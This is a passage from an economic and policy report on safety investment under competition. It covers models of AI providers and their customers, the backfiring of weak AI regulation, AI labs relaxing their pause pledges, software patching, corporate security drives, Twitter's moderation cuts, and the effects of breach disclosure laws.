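Each decision depends on what the firms expect to happen next, so Tsoy solves the stages in reverse order. In the last stage, an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs per sale, so it sells more, partly by taking business from other agencies. When it chooses its safety training in the third stage, it counts the sales it will take from others as a gain, although the industry as a whole gains nothing from them. Each agency therefore invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

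The size of this effect depends on the number of customers, m, and on how similar their products are, γ, which runs from 0 to 1. A customer's own profit is (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times as sensitive to its costs as the industry's profit is. With five customers and γ = 0.5, the ratio is 2.3. If accident costs fall in inverse proportion to safety training, each customer invests about 1.5 times as much as is best for the industry.

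In the same example, customers still invest slightly less than would be best for the public once gains to consumers are included, even before counting any direct harm from accidents. Adding competitors doesn't raise the amount each one invests, because each then sells less and has less to gain from lower costs.

A model provider pays nothing for its customers' accidents, so it benefits from a safer model only through higher fees. Suppose extra training would cost the provider 60 and save each of five customers 20. The customers would gain 100 in total, but if bargaining gives the provider half of that, it gets only 50, so it skips the training. All five customers would be better off paying for the training together, but each bargains with the provider separately.

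With seven customers, the provider would get 70 and do the training, because one round of training serves them all. A provider with enough customers may do so much safety work that the customers need to add none. In the model, a provider also invests more in safety if it charges a flat subscription than if it charges for each unit of text, because charging per unit discourages use.

Tsoy also considers making the provider legally responsible for some of its customers' accidents. If this only moves existing liability from the customers to the provider, total safety investment doesn't change. The provider recovers the cost through higher fees, which the customers accept because they now owe less after an accident. New liability for harm that nobody previously paid for can raise investment if safety training can prevent most of that harm.

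### When a minimum standard backfires

A government could set a minimum safety standard for the customers' finished products. In Tsoy's model, a standard below the level customers already achieve changes nothing. A higher standard makes customers put more effort into safety, and the provider puts in at least as much as before. A standard for the provider's AI also never reduces total safety. Very strict standards could lead customers to give up on AI or make the provider leave the market. Tsoy also assumes the government can enforce the rules perfectly.

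*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The developer raises safety to a level b₀, and the specialist then raises it to b₁. Buyers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms agree in advance on how to share the revenue.

In a simple version with equal shares, the developer earns b₁/2 − b₀² and the specialist earns b₁/2 − (b₁ − b₀)². Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 and each firm earns 0.1875.

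Now suppose the government requires the specialist's product to have a safety level of at least 0.4, which it already exceeds. The developer can stop doing safety work, because the specialist will have to make up the difference. The specialist then raises safety from zero to 0.4. The developer's profit rises to 0.2, the specialist's falls to 0.04, and the product is less safe than before the rule.

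| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by continuing its own safety work, because a product that barely met the minimum would bring in too little revenue. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule will backfire whenever costs have this general form and the two firms share the revenue.

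In the last row of the table, a rule makes the product safer and raises each firm's profit to 0.25. Each firm benefits from the other's safety work, but once the revenue shares are fixed, neither can trust the other to do more than is in its own interest. A rule that binds both firms solves this problem, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

The two models give different results largely because the firms bargain at different times. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms divide the revenue before either does any safety work, so the developer gets no reward for saving the specialist money. In Tsoy's model, the provider trains its AI before bargaining, so if a rule makes safety more expensive for customers, they will pay more for an AI on which the provider has already done much of the safety work.

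Tsoy's order fits a company that buys access to a finished model at a negotiated price. A long partnership with fixed revenue shares is closer to the model of Laufer and colleagues. A regulator that doesn't know which arrangement is more common can reduce the risk that its standards backfire by setting them for both developers and the businesses that use their models.

### What AI labs have done under competition

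In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. It linked the change to pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI said automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the process.

Both explanations could be true. Automated tests can fit more work into a week, so a shorter test period doesn't prove that total safety effort fell. But outside testers who have to learn how a new model behaves can't always work faster, and some faults appear only after long use. The reports are consistent with the race model, but they don't show how much more or less testing OpenAI would have done without rivals.

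Changes to the labs' written promises are easier to document. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with a third version that weakened an earlier commitment. Many people had understood that commitment as a promise to pause development if the company couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place, even if its rivals carried on.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the employee who led the revision, defends the change in a personal capacity. It argues that the policy was never meant "to get responsible actors to unilaterally slow down when others won't". The old policy implied that Anthropic would soon have to protect its models against state-backed hackers. The employee thought this might require a pause of several years, and did not think such a pause would be good for safety unless other developers paused too.

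The author also doubts that a pause by one company would persuade governments to act, because the evidence of danger may stay unclear for a long time. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards because it felt it could no longer show convincingly that the danger they addressed was small. More than nine months later, after considerable effort, including a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused under those conditions might look as if it had raised a false alarm.

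The essay also argues that rigid promises can direct safety effort to the wrong places. Anthropic's security work concentrated on a few measures, such as limiting how quickly data could leave its systems, perhaps at the expense of many smaller improvements. But the author credits the old policy with getting departments to work together to stop users from bypassing the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. A published target can therefore increase safety effort even if the company would not pause after missing it.

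The author had pushed for the revision for about a year, so the essay argues for one side. Its argument about unilateral pauses is only partly consistent with the race models. Gan finds that one lab's restraint lowers the risk, though much less than a common rule does, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if the restraint is credible. A promise with an exception for what competitors do is less credible, so it gives them less reason to slow down.

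The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. One of the index's expert reviewers said that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments made in earlier versions of its framework.

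The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its reviewers relied mainly on public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Their finding is about the companies' promises and doesn't measure how much they spend on safety. A lab could weaken its pledge to pause and still hire more testers. In the same index, the reviewers noted that several of these companies had published fuller safety frameworks.

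Anthropic and OpenAI have also said they support having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these statements apply only if leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under terms that outsiders can verify. None of the companies has promised to go first. A lab would take this position whether it sincerely wanted a common rule or expected the conditions never to be met.

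Competition has not prevented every costly delay. OpenAI began the two-week training halt described earlier without waiting for its rivals, but only after the Hugging Face break-in.

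## Software makers: patching and security drives after public failures

Software makers dealt with the cost of delay long before AI labs did. They release programs that still have faults and later send customers patches to fix them. This often makes commercial sense and sometimes benefits customers too, though it can look careless.

### Why firms sell first and fix later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a firm that chooses when to release a program and how much to invest in fixing it afterwards. Developing a patch is a fixed cost, because sending it to ten million customers costs hardly more than sending it to one. But the cost of delaying the release grows with the number of customers.

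Suppose a software firm could remove 20 faults by testing for another month, but doing so would reduce its profit by $2 per copy. Patching those faults after release would cost $50,000 each, or $1 million in total. The maker of a physical product would have to repair every unit, at $5 per unit.

| Copies sold | Cost of a month's delay | Cost of patching software later | Cost of repairing a physical product later |
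|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $0.2 million | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| 10 million | $20 million | $1 million | $50 million |

The small software firm tests for another month, while the large one releases at once. The maker of the physical product waits at either size, because its repair bill grows as fast as its cost of delay. More generally, in the 2006 model, a larger market leads a software firm to release earlier with more bugs but doesn't affect the quality of physical goods. With comparable costs, a software monopolist releases a buggier product than a physical-goods monopolist but invests more in support after the sale.

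The software monopolist in the model still releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. A plausible reason is that customers gain from having a program sooner, but the monopolist can't capture all of that gain in the price. In an earlier version, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) added a competitor. The firm with the more valuable product then releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs, and invests more in patching. Competition can therefore move safety effort from before release to afterwards.

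Early release looks worse when harm to outsiders is counted. If criminals used the 20 faults to attack outsiders before the patches arrived, and did $3 of harm per copy sold, releasing early would save the large firm $19 million but cost outsiders $30 million.

Patches also protect only the customers who install them. *The effect of liability and patch release on software security*, which also models a monopolist, finds that patching can improve security and benefit society if patches are cheap for customers to install or for the vendor to develop. Zorz (2026), in *EU cyber scores look healthy*, reports that 45% of IT service providers surveyed for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, took over three months to patch critical systems. An AI lab that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every customer at once, which makes fixing problems after release both more effective and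 more tempting.

### What the licence leaves with the customer

Software licences typically offer the program "as is" and limit the customer's claims to roughly the price paid. M.A. Mortenson, a construction company, blamed a bug in Timberline's bidding software for a bid that was $1.95 million too low. In 2000, the Supreme Court of Washington State enforced the licence, which capped Timberline's liability at the licence fee.

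If a program costs $1,000 and its failure costs a customer $100,000, the customer bears at least 99% of the loss under such a licence. The seller then loses money mainly when customers leave. Outsiders never agreed to the licence, but they face the problems of proof described earlier.

A new EU directive on product liability limits this protection for products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so people can claim for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving negligence, and a licence can't exclude those claims. The directive doesn't cover damage to property or data used only for business, so a case like Mortenson's would still depend on the contract.

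### Disclosure, competitors and share prices

Someone who discovers a flaw can tell the vendor privately or publish it. Publishing warns customers but also helps attackers. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University usually tells the vendor first and publishes after 45 days, whether or not a patch is ready.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from CERT and the security company SecurityFocus to study how disclosing a flaw affects how quickly vendors patch it. They found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, raising a vendor's daily chance of releasing a patch from 2% to 5% would cut the average wait from 50 days to 20. Vendors also patched severe flaws sooner, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source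 ones.

This is good evidence that publicity speeds up repairs, but weaker evidence that it raises total safety effort. A vendor might rush one patch by taking engineers away from unpublished flaws. Customers aren't necessarily safer, since attackers learn of the flaw at the same time.

Several vendors often share a flaw because they use the same code. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) estimated the effect of competition on patching times by comparing flaws that affected different numbers of vendors. Vendors patched a flaw faster when more of their direct competitors shared it, and also when more vendors in other markets did. Lost sales can explain only the effect of direct competitors. Vendors in other markets probably matter because any of them may reveal the flaw by patching it, which puts the other vendors' customers at risk.

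Patches can come faster when there is less competition. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) studied ten years of patches for web browsers, which are free to users and earn money from advertising. Vendors patched faster when the market was more concentrated, although the effect was weaker for a very dominant vendor. This fits the fixed-cost argument, since a vendor with many users earns more from each patch, but one whose users have few alternatives risks less by patching slowly.

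Investors also react to software flaws. *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* (Telang and Wattal, 2005) examined 147 announcements about 18 vendors, comparing each vendor's share price after the news with the price predicted from overall market movement. Vendors lost about 0.6% of their value on average, or $860 million. A 0.6% loss of that size corresponds to a company worth over $140 billion, so the dollar figure mostly reflects giants such as Microsoft.

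A vendor's share price fell more when the flaw was severe and when the vendor had no patch ready. A vendor that cares about its share price therefore has a reason to prepare patches before flaws become public. It also has a reason to keep flaws secret, because investors can't react to flaws they don't know about.

### Microsoft stops work on Windows

In 2001 the Code Red worm, a self-spreading program, infected hundreds of thousands of computers through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft had released a patch about a month earlier, but many customers hadn't installed it. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September.

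In January 2002 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told employees to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. The company soon halted Windows development so that 8,500 engineers could train in security and review existing code. In July Gates wrote that the work, planned for 30 days, had taken nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million.

That was less than half of one per cent of Microsoft's annual revenue, which was about $28 billion at the time. The full cost was probably higher, because stopping the engineers' normal work also delayed later products. Still, Microsoft dominated the market for desktop operating systems, so it could withstand a two-month delay more easily than a company with close rivals.

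Some of the effort lasted. In 2004 Microsoft made most of its products follow the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of procedures that includes analysing a design for likely attacks and reviewing security before release. In 2014, during large layoffs, the company closed its separate Trustworthy Computing group and moved many of the remaining staff to other divisions. The procedures outlasted the group, but outsiders can't tell how much of the extra effort survived, because a company can follow procedures with more or less care and Microsoft didn't publish a regular count of its security staff over those years.

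### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft started its second drive in November 2023. According to Petri's *Microsoft Reinforces Cybersecurity Commitment in Latest Secure Future Initiative Report*, it followed a breach of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, in which China-based hackers accessed US government emails. The State Department had detected the intrusion with detailed activity logs that Microsoft then sold only with its more expensive licences. Customers on cheaper licences were therefore less able to detect a break-in that was partly Microsoft's fault. After criticism, Microsoft gave more customers access to such logs at no extra charge.

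In April 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and industry experts, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It recommended that the company's leaders consider delaying new cloud features until they had made substantial security improvements. In May Microsoft expanded the initiative to six areas of work, according to its own account in BusinessWorld, *A commitment to a safer future for the Philippines*. It also tied part of senior executives' pay to security.

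The board's report probably contributed to the expansion, but Microsoft was also under pressure from a breach it had disclosed in January 2024, in which Russian hackers broke into some of its executives' email. The US government dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

Microsoft called its Secure Future Initiative (SFI) the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history. *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects that claim because Microsoft kept developing its core software during the initiative, whereas in 2002 it stopped. But the newer effort is far larger by hours worked. In April 2025, Microsoft's *Securing our future* reported work equivalent to 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, or about 31,000 years of labour. The 2002 halt took about 1,400 years of labour, if all 8,500 engineers spent two months on it.

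The staffing figure is hard to interpret. Microsoft first reported the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers in September 2024, when the initiative was almost 11 months old. If the April 2025 figure covers the initiative's first 17 months, the average was 22,000. In a November 2025 progress report, Microsoft reported the equivalent of 35,000 engineers working full-time on security.

Thirty-five thousand people would be about 15% of Microsoft's workforce, which numbered 228,000 in mid-2024. Microsoft hasn't given a comparable figure for the period before the initiative, so it's unclear how much the breach added to its security effort. Many of these engineers may already have been working on security, and others may have done routine maintenance that the company now counts as security work. The figures do suggest that the effort lasted at least two years.

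Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), the July 2026 announcement, gives results instead of staff numbers:

- Login protection that resists phishing covered 99.97% of combinations of users and devices, up from a reported 99.6% of employees and devices in November 2025.
- Microsoft had added more than 100 methods of detecting attacks during the year, for a total of over 350.
- Automated systems were patching about 3 million vulnerabilities a month in containers, which are packages of software that run in isolation.

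According to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three objectives of its Secure Future Initiative had reached their targets, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. These are Microsoft's own measures of its safeguards, not counts of successful attacks. In July 2025, attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, that an earlier patch hadn't properly fixed. This shows why the number of patches is a poor measure of safety, though one failure doesn't prove that the initiative was ineffective.

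Automation will make future staffing figures harder to interpret, as it does for OpenAI's shorter test periods. Microsoft now uses AI to search its cloud services for weaknesses, and its engineers confirmed more than 90% of the findings.

### Twitter after its sale

Safety effort at Twitter, now called X, fell quickly when the owner and the finances changed. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 in a deal that left it with about $13 billion of debt, and then made deep cuts. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, used its legal powers to obtain figures on the company's trust-and-safety staff, who monitor and act on abuse, and published them in January 2024.

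| Staff | Before the sale | May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust-and-safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Trust-and-safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed by the company | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators employed by contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

The company might have replaced some of these people with better software, but it had cut the engineers who would have built it more than any other group. It also became 20% slower to respond to reports of hateful conduct in public posts and 75% slower for private messages.

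The safety share would have misrepresented these cuts. Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that the company's total staff had fallen from just under 8,000 to about 1,500, a drop of roughly 80%. Trust-and-safety staff, most of them contractors, fell by only 30%, so their ratio to the company's own workforce rose even though 1,213 of them left.

The figures don't show how much of the decline came from financial pressure. Musk also believed that Twitter had removed too much speech, so he might have made some of the same cuts even if the company had been richer. Advertisers were leaving, some over concerns about moderation, which should have given the company a reason to spend more on it. The company made the cuts anyway, so the threat of losing customers isn't always enough to protect a safety budget.

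### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, sets security rules for most hardware and software sold in the EU. By December 2026, manufacturers have to report two kinds of event: attacks that exploit a vulnerability in their products, and severe incidents that affect the products' security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives the deadlines, which have applied since 11 September 2026:

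1. An early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem.
2. A full notification within 72 hours.
3. A final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

The duty also covers products sold before September (Stanislavova, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), organisations that support open-source software must also report, to the extent that they are involved in developing a product.

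Most of the Act's other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products will then have to be sold without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. Manufacturers will also have to fix vulnerabilities promptly and provide free security updates, usually for at least five years. Most manufacturers can assess their own products, but independent bodies will check higher-risk ones such as firewalls. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

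These rules will still let a company sell a product first and fix it later, but it will no longer be able to release a product with exploitable flaws it knows about or stop supporting it soon after the sale. Like the lawsuits over undisclosed risks, a ban on known flaws could discourage companies from searching thoroughly, but the Act also requires regular security testing.

It is too early to tell whether the Act has made software safer, but there are some signs that companies are preparing for it. Digital Watch's *ENISA finds Cyber Resilience Act driving SBOM adoption across industries* describes a survey from late 2025 that found the Act was speeding up investment in software bills of materials. These lists of a program's components help a company check whether a newly discovered flaw affects its products. The survey took place before the reporting duties began, which suggests that a coming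 rule can raise spending in advance, but it relies on organisations' own accounts of their plans and reasons.

Smaller companies seem less prepared. In an ENISA survey of 194 organisations in 31 countries, conducted in February and March 2026, 66% had heard of the Cyber Resilience Act (Martel Innovate, *Cyber Resilience Act for SMEs*), but few of those were ready in practice (EU Retail Platform, *ENISA SME CRA Survey Report*, 2026). In a 2025 survey of the open-source community, cited in Liu's *The CRA Readiness Reality* (2026), 62% of respondents had little or no familiarity with the Act. The Linux Foundation's *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness Report*, based on 843 respondents, found no improvement a year later.

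Some of the delay may be reasonable. By June 2026 the EU had not yet formally listed any of the technical standards that companies could use to show compliance, so a small firm that invested early risked having to redo the work.

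## Corporate cybersecurity: budgets and hiring after breaches

Companies that sell no software still have to protect their networks and the data they hold. When they fail, part of the harm falls on customers whose card numbers or medical records are stolen. Thousands of companies face similar attacks and hundreds report a breach each year, so researchers can compare companies that had a breach with companies that didn't. They can't do this with frontier labs because there are too few of them.

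### Security budgets

IANS, a research and advisory firm for security executives, and Artico Search, a recruitment company, survey chief information security officers (CISOs) every year. IANS's *2025 security budget benchmark summary report* (2025) draws on responses from 587 CISOs and reports that security accounts for 10.9% of IT spending, down from 11.9% in 2024 but up from 8.6% in 2020.

Security budgets still grew on average while their share of IT spending fell. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Teams Hit by Lowest Budget Growth in Five Years* (2025) reports average growth of 4% in 2025, half the previous year's rate. At a company with average figures, IT spending must have grown by about 14% for security's share to drop that far. IANS thinks AI and cloud computing probably drove that increase. Security spending stayed flat as a share of revenue.

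Small companies spend a larger share of their revenue on cybersecurity. The journalist Jones (2026) reports in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* that, according to IANS, companies with revenue of up to $100 million spend about $1 million a year, while those above $10 billion spend more than $30 million. That is at least 1% of revenue for the small companies and about 0.3% for a company with revenue just above $10 billion. Some security spending is a fixed cost, so the difference doesn't show that small companies are more careful.

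Budgets grew faster than average in finance, insurance and technology in 2025, and slowest in healthcare, business services, and retail and hospitality. But a separate survey of more than 200 CISOs in retail and hospitality found that security spending rose from 0.57% to 0.75% of revenue, an increase of nearly a third. RH-ISAC, the association that ran the survey with IANS, calls this growth modest in *CISO Benchmark Report Finds AI Driving New Era of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* (2026) gives IT spending in the same survey as 3.9% of revenue, which would put security at about 19% of IT spending rather than 10.9%. Such averages depend on which companies reply, and a few large spenders can move them, so a change of a point or two from one year to the next is weak evidence.

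In the 2026 IANS survey of 500 US security executives, budgets grew by 5% on average, but the median growth was zero. Muncaster (2026), in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*, quotes IANS's conclusion that a company's ownership and financial performance matter most for budget growth. Hinton (2026), in *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink*, reports that budgets rose by an average of 14% at venture-backed companies and 1% at government bodies and nonprofits. Of the CISOs whose budgets shrank, 78% cited company-wide cost-cutting. This agrees with the evidence from airlines and workplace injuries that safety effort depends partly on how much money a company has.

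Breaches at other firms seem to have little effect on security budgets. Among CISOs with growing budgets, 48% cited higher business or operational risk, but only 3% cited a major breach in their industry.

Other surveys found much more budget growth. BCG, a consultancy, found that over 80% of about 300 security leaders were still increasing their budgets into 2027. *AI drives cyber budgets yet remains first on the chop list* (Tarre, 2026) reports a survey of 750 IT decision-makers in which 95% of organisations planned an increase in 2026. Exabeam, which sells security software, paid for the survey. Both companies benefit if executives believe that other firms are spending more. IANS and Artico also have an interest in reporting growth, because their clients can use the figures to ask for money, so their finding of flat budgets is more believable. They also asked about this year's budget,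 while the other two surveys relied at least partly on plans.

### What breached companies plan to spend

IBM publishes a yearly study of companies that have suffered a breach. According to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026), the latest edition covers 602 organisations worldwide, and 64% of them planned to spend more on security after the breach. The proportion was 51% in 2023, 63% in 2024 and 49% in 2025, so there is no clear trend.

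Many of these companies would have raised their budgets anyway. The IANS surveys give a rough idea of how many.

| Year | Breached companies planning to spend more (IBM) | Companies in general that raised their budget (IANS) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 51% | 63% |
| 2024 | 63% | 62% |
| 2025 | 49% | 47% |
| 2026 | 64% | 45% |

Until 2026, breached companies were hardly more likely to plan an increase in security spending than companies in general were to make one. The comparison is crude, because IBM's sample of breached companies is global while the latest IANS sample of companies in general is American, and because some plans never become budgets. Counting plans rather than budgets should make the breached companies look more responsive than they are.

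The 19-point gap in 2026 could be a response to breaches or could reflect fear of attackers who use AI. In May 2026 IBM's researchers went back to 456 of the 602 organisations, and 85% planned to spend more after learning what frontier AI models could do in cyberattacks. IBM concludes that companies are starting to invest before an incident rather than after one, which would be a sensible response to news that attacks are more likely to succeed. However, IBM sells security products, and many of the 85% had presumably already planned an increase because of their own breach.

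A typical breach may also cost too little to change a large company's plans. IBM (2026) puts the average cost at $4.99 million, which is about two months of security spending for a company with a budget of $30 million a year. That figure covers the company's own costs but excludes most of the harm to the people whose data the company lost.

### Job advertisements after a breach

Job advertisements are better evidence than plans, because a company that places one has usually approved a salary. Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2022), in *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, combined about 200 million US online job postings from 2010 to 2020 with a public list of data breaches. They matched the two by company name and address and dropped organisations with fewer than 100 postings. This left 1,435 organisations that had suffered a breach and 87,628 that never had.

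They used difference-in-differences, and the main outcome was whether an organisation advertised at least one cybersecurity job in a given month. They defined these jobs broadly, including database administrators and systems analysts. They counted only each organisation's first breach and looked at the six months before and after it became public.

The table shows the change in the chance of advertising a job, in percentage points.

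| Type of breach | Cybersecurity jobs | Legal and public relations jobs |
|---|---|---|
| All breaches | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| Hacking and card fraud | +3.6 | +2.2 |
| Lost or stolen papers and devices | No clear change | No clear change |
| Breaches with high media attention | +6.6 | No clear change |

The overall effect is small. In a given month, about two in every 100 breached organisations advertise for security staff when they otherwise wouldn't have. The chance of advertising such a job was 25% in an average month, so the increase is about a twelfth. Bana and colleagues think the response is probably well below what would be best for society.

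After a breach, organisations' monthly security job postings rose from 3.7 to 4.9, or 31%, but their job postings of all kinds also rose by 26%. The breach accounts for only 0.4 of the 1.2 additional security postings in a difference-in-differences estimate, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have greatly exaggerated its effect.

Even the increase of 0.4 in security postings could partly reflect general growth. The same method gives an increase of 15.6 postings a month for unrelated jobs, which is about 10% of their earlier level, compared with about 11% for security postings. The estimate for unrelated jobs is too imprecise to rule out zero. The result for the chance of advertising any security job is more convincing, because the chance of advertising unrelated jobs showed no clear change.

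The response was also slow. Breached organisations advertised no more security jobs than the others in the first two months. From the third month they were about three percentage points more likely to advertise them, and the effect was still growing at six months, when the study's data end. The data therefore can't show whether the organisations built a permanent team or filled a few posts and stopped.

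Breached organisations were much larger than the rest, with 129 postings a month against 11. The two groups' hiring followed similar paths before the breach, but large companies could still have reacted differently to another event at the same time. Breaches involving lost papers and devices had no clear effect on hiring, which makes this explanation somewhat less likely.

Job postings miss some kinds of safety effort and overstate others. A company that brings in a contractor or retrains its own staff may post nothing, while a company that fires its security chief and advertises for another appears to be expanding its security team. Staff also account for only a little over a third of security budgets, according to Muncaster, while software's share rose from 29% to 35% in a year. Future studies of hiring will therefore capture less of companies' security effort.

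### Public attention

Bana and colleagues measured attention to breaches by news coverage from over 50,000 sources and by Google searches for the company's name together with "data breach". After breaches with heavy coverage, the chance of advertising a security job rose by 6.6 percentage points, three times the average effect. After heavily searched breaches, it rose by 6.0 points. Legal and public relations hiring did not clearly rise in either group. After breaches that attracted little attention, both kinds of hiring rose slightly.

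The number of stolen records explains little of the coverage once the 21 breaches of more than a million records are excluded, which weakens the objection that bigger breaches both attract more coverage and leave more to repair. Other differences could still matter. For example, reporters might prefer stories about companies that ignored basic precautions, and those companies would have the most hiring to do. Publicity is a plausible cause here, as it is for the earlier finding that software vendors patch a flaw faster after somebody publishes it.

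Service companies, such as banks and shops, hired more security staff after a breach, while manufacturers and builders showed no clear response. Service companies hold more sensitive data about individuals and depend more on those people's trust. But fewer than 5% of the breached organisations produced goods, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect among them.

### Share prices and customers

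A breach can also change what investors and directors believe about a company. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) starts with a model in which everybody already knows how likely an attack is, so a successful attack is just bad luck. The owners pay for the damage, but a company with enough money has no reason to change its policies, and its reputation stays the same.

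When attackers took personal financial information, shareholders lost much more than the direct costs of the attack. *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (2018), an earlier version of the research, reports an average loss of 1.1% of market value after a breach of customers' personal data, or $110 million for a company worth $10 billion. Attacked companies then cut their chief executives' bonuses and strengthened their risk management. Investors and directors seem to have learned that the company was in more danger than they had thought.

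That change affects more senior people than a couple of extra job advertisements would, because a chief executive whose bonus has shrunk has a personal reason to care about the next attack. But the resulting increase in safety effort is hard to measure, because a board can strengthen risk management by setting up a committee as well as by hiring engineers.

Other estimates of the loss are smaller. Bana and colleagues cite a 2019 review that found a brief fall of about 0.3%, except after a few catastrophic breaches. NTU Singapore (2026) reports that share prices often fall after a breach but tend to recover within days. It also found that companies with strong security credentials after a breach face less long-run risk, so investors might reward repairs even if they soon forget the breach.

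Companies can also reduce the loss by announcing a breach when people are busy with other news. Bana and colleagues describe research by Foerderer and Schuetz in which the median company's loss fell from $347 million to $85 million when the news was unusually heavy. Managers can therefore avoid some of the scrutiny that seems to encourage security hiring.

Customers often stay with a company after a breach. Bana and colleagues cite a survey in which only 11% of respondents stopped dealing with a company after one. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) found no evidence that a US retailer's revenue fell after a large breach. Kamiya and colleagues did find slower sales growth at large companies and retailers after attackers took financial information. A study of one retailer isn't conclusive, but the threat of losing customers looks too weak to rely on.

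### Laws that require disclosure

A company that can keep a breach secret avoids most of these losses. California passed a law in 2002 that requires companies to disclose breaches, and by 2018 every other state had done the same. These laws are meant to raise the private loss from a breach by making sure that customers, investors and lawyers hear about it, without setting how much companies must spend on security.

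*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) tested whether California's disclosure law made companies take more care of their web servers. The study tracked when 213,810 companies updated their server software and applied security patches in the years before and after the law, and compared companies the law covered with those it did not. Bana and colleagues cite it among the studies in which government intervention improved security to some extent.

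Server software is a good measure because outsiders can often see which version a website uses, so the researcher doesn't have to trust the company's account. But it covers only one fairly cheap precaution. A company might update its public servers and neglect internal systems that outsiders can't see.

*Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* estimated the effects of state disclosure laws by using differences in when states passed them. After a law passed, companies became more likely to increase their investment in cybersecurity, and investors accepted a lower return for holding their shares, which suggests that they saw less risk. This return fell less for companies that had already taken precautions, which is consistent with the laws prompting the others to catch up.

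It is less clear that this effort prevented breaches. In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) compared states before and after they passed breach notification laws. They found no decrease in the number or size of breaches, and no long-term decrease in the misuse of stolen data. Their estimates are precise enough that they would probably have detected a large effect. But other research finds fewer breaches at companies subject to the laws, especially those that rely heavily on sensitive customer data.

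The effect of a disclosure law is hard to measure partly because the law also changes how many breaches become public. If companies suffer 100 breaches a year and reveal 40, and a law then cuts the number to 80 but raises the proportion revealed to 60%, the public count rises from 40 to 48 even though breaches have fallen by a fifth. Changes in reporting are less likely to explain the result on misuse, because criminals' use of stolen data can come to light without any report from the company.

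Both sets of findings could be right. Companies may do somewhat more about security in response to the laws, but not enough to stop attackers who can look for another way in.

### Why the biggest spenders can have the most breaches

The companies that spend the most on security may also have the most breaches, even when every dollar reduces the risk. The breach function from the earlier worked example shows how this can happen. In the next table, three companies would each lose 100 in a breach, but they differ in how vulnerable they are if they spend nothing. Each spends the amount that is best for it.

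| Chance of a breach without spending | Security spending | Chance of a breach after spending |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10% |
| 40% | 10 | 20% |
| 90% | 20 | 30% |

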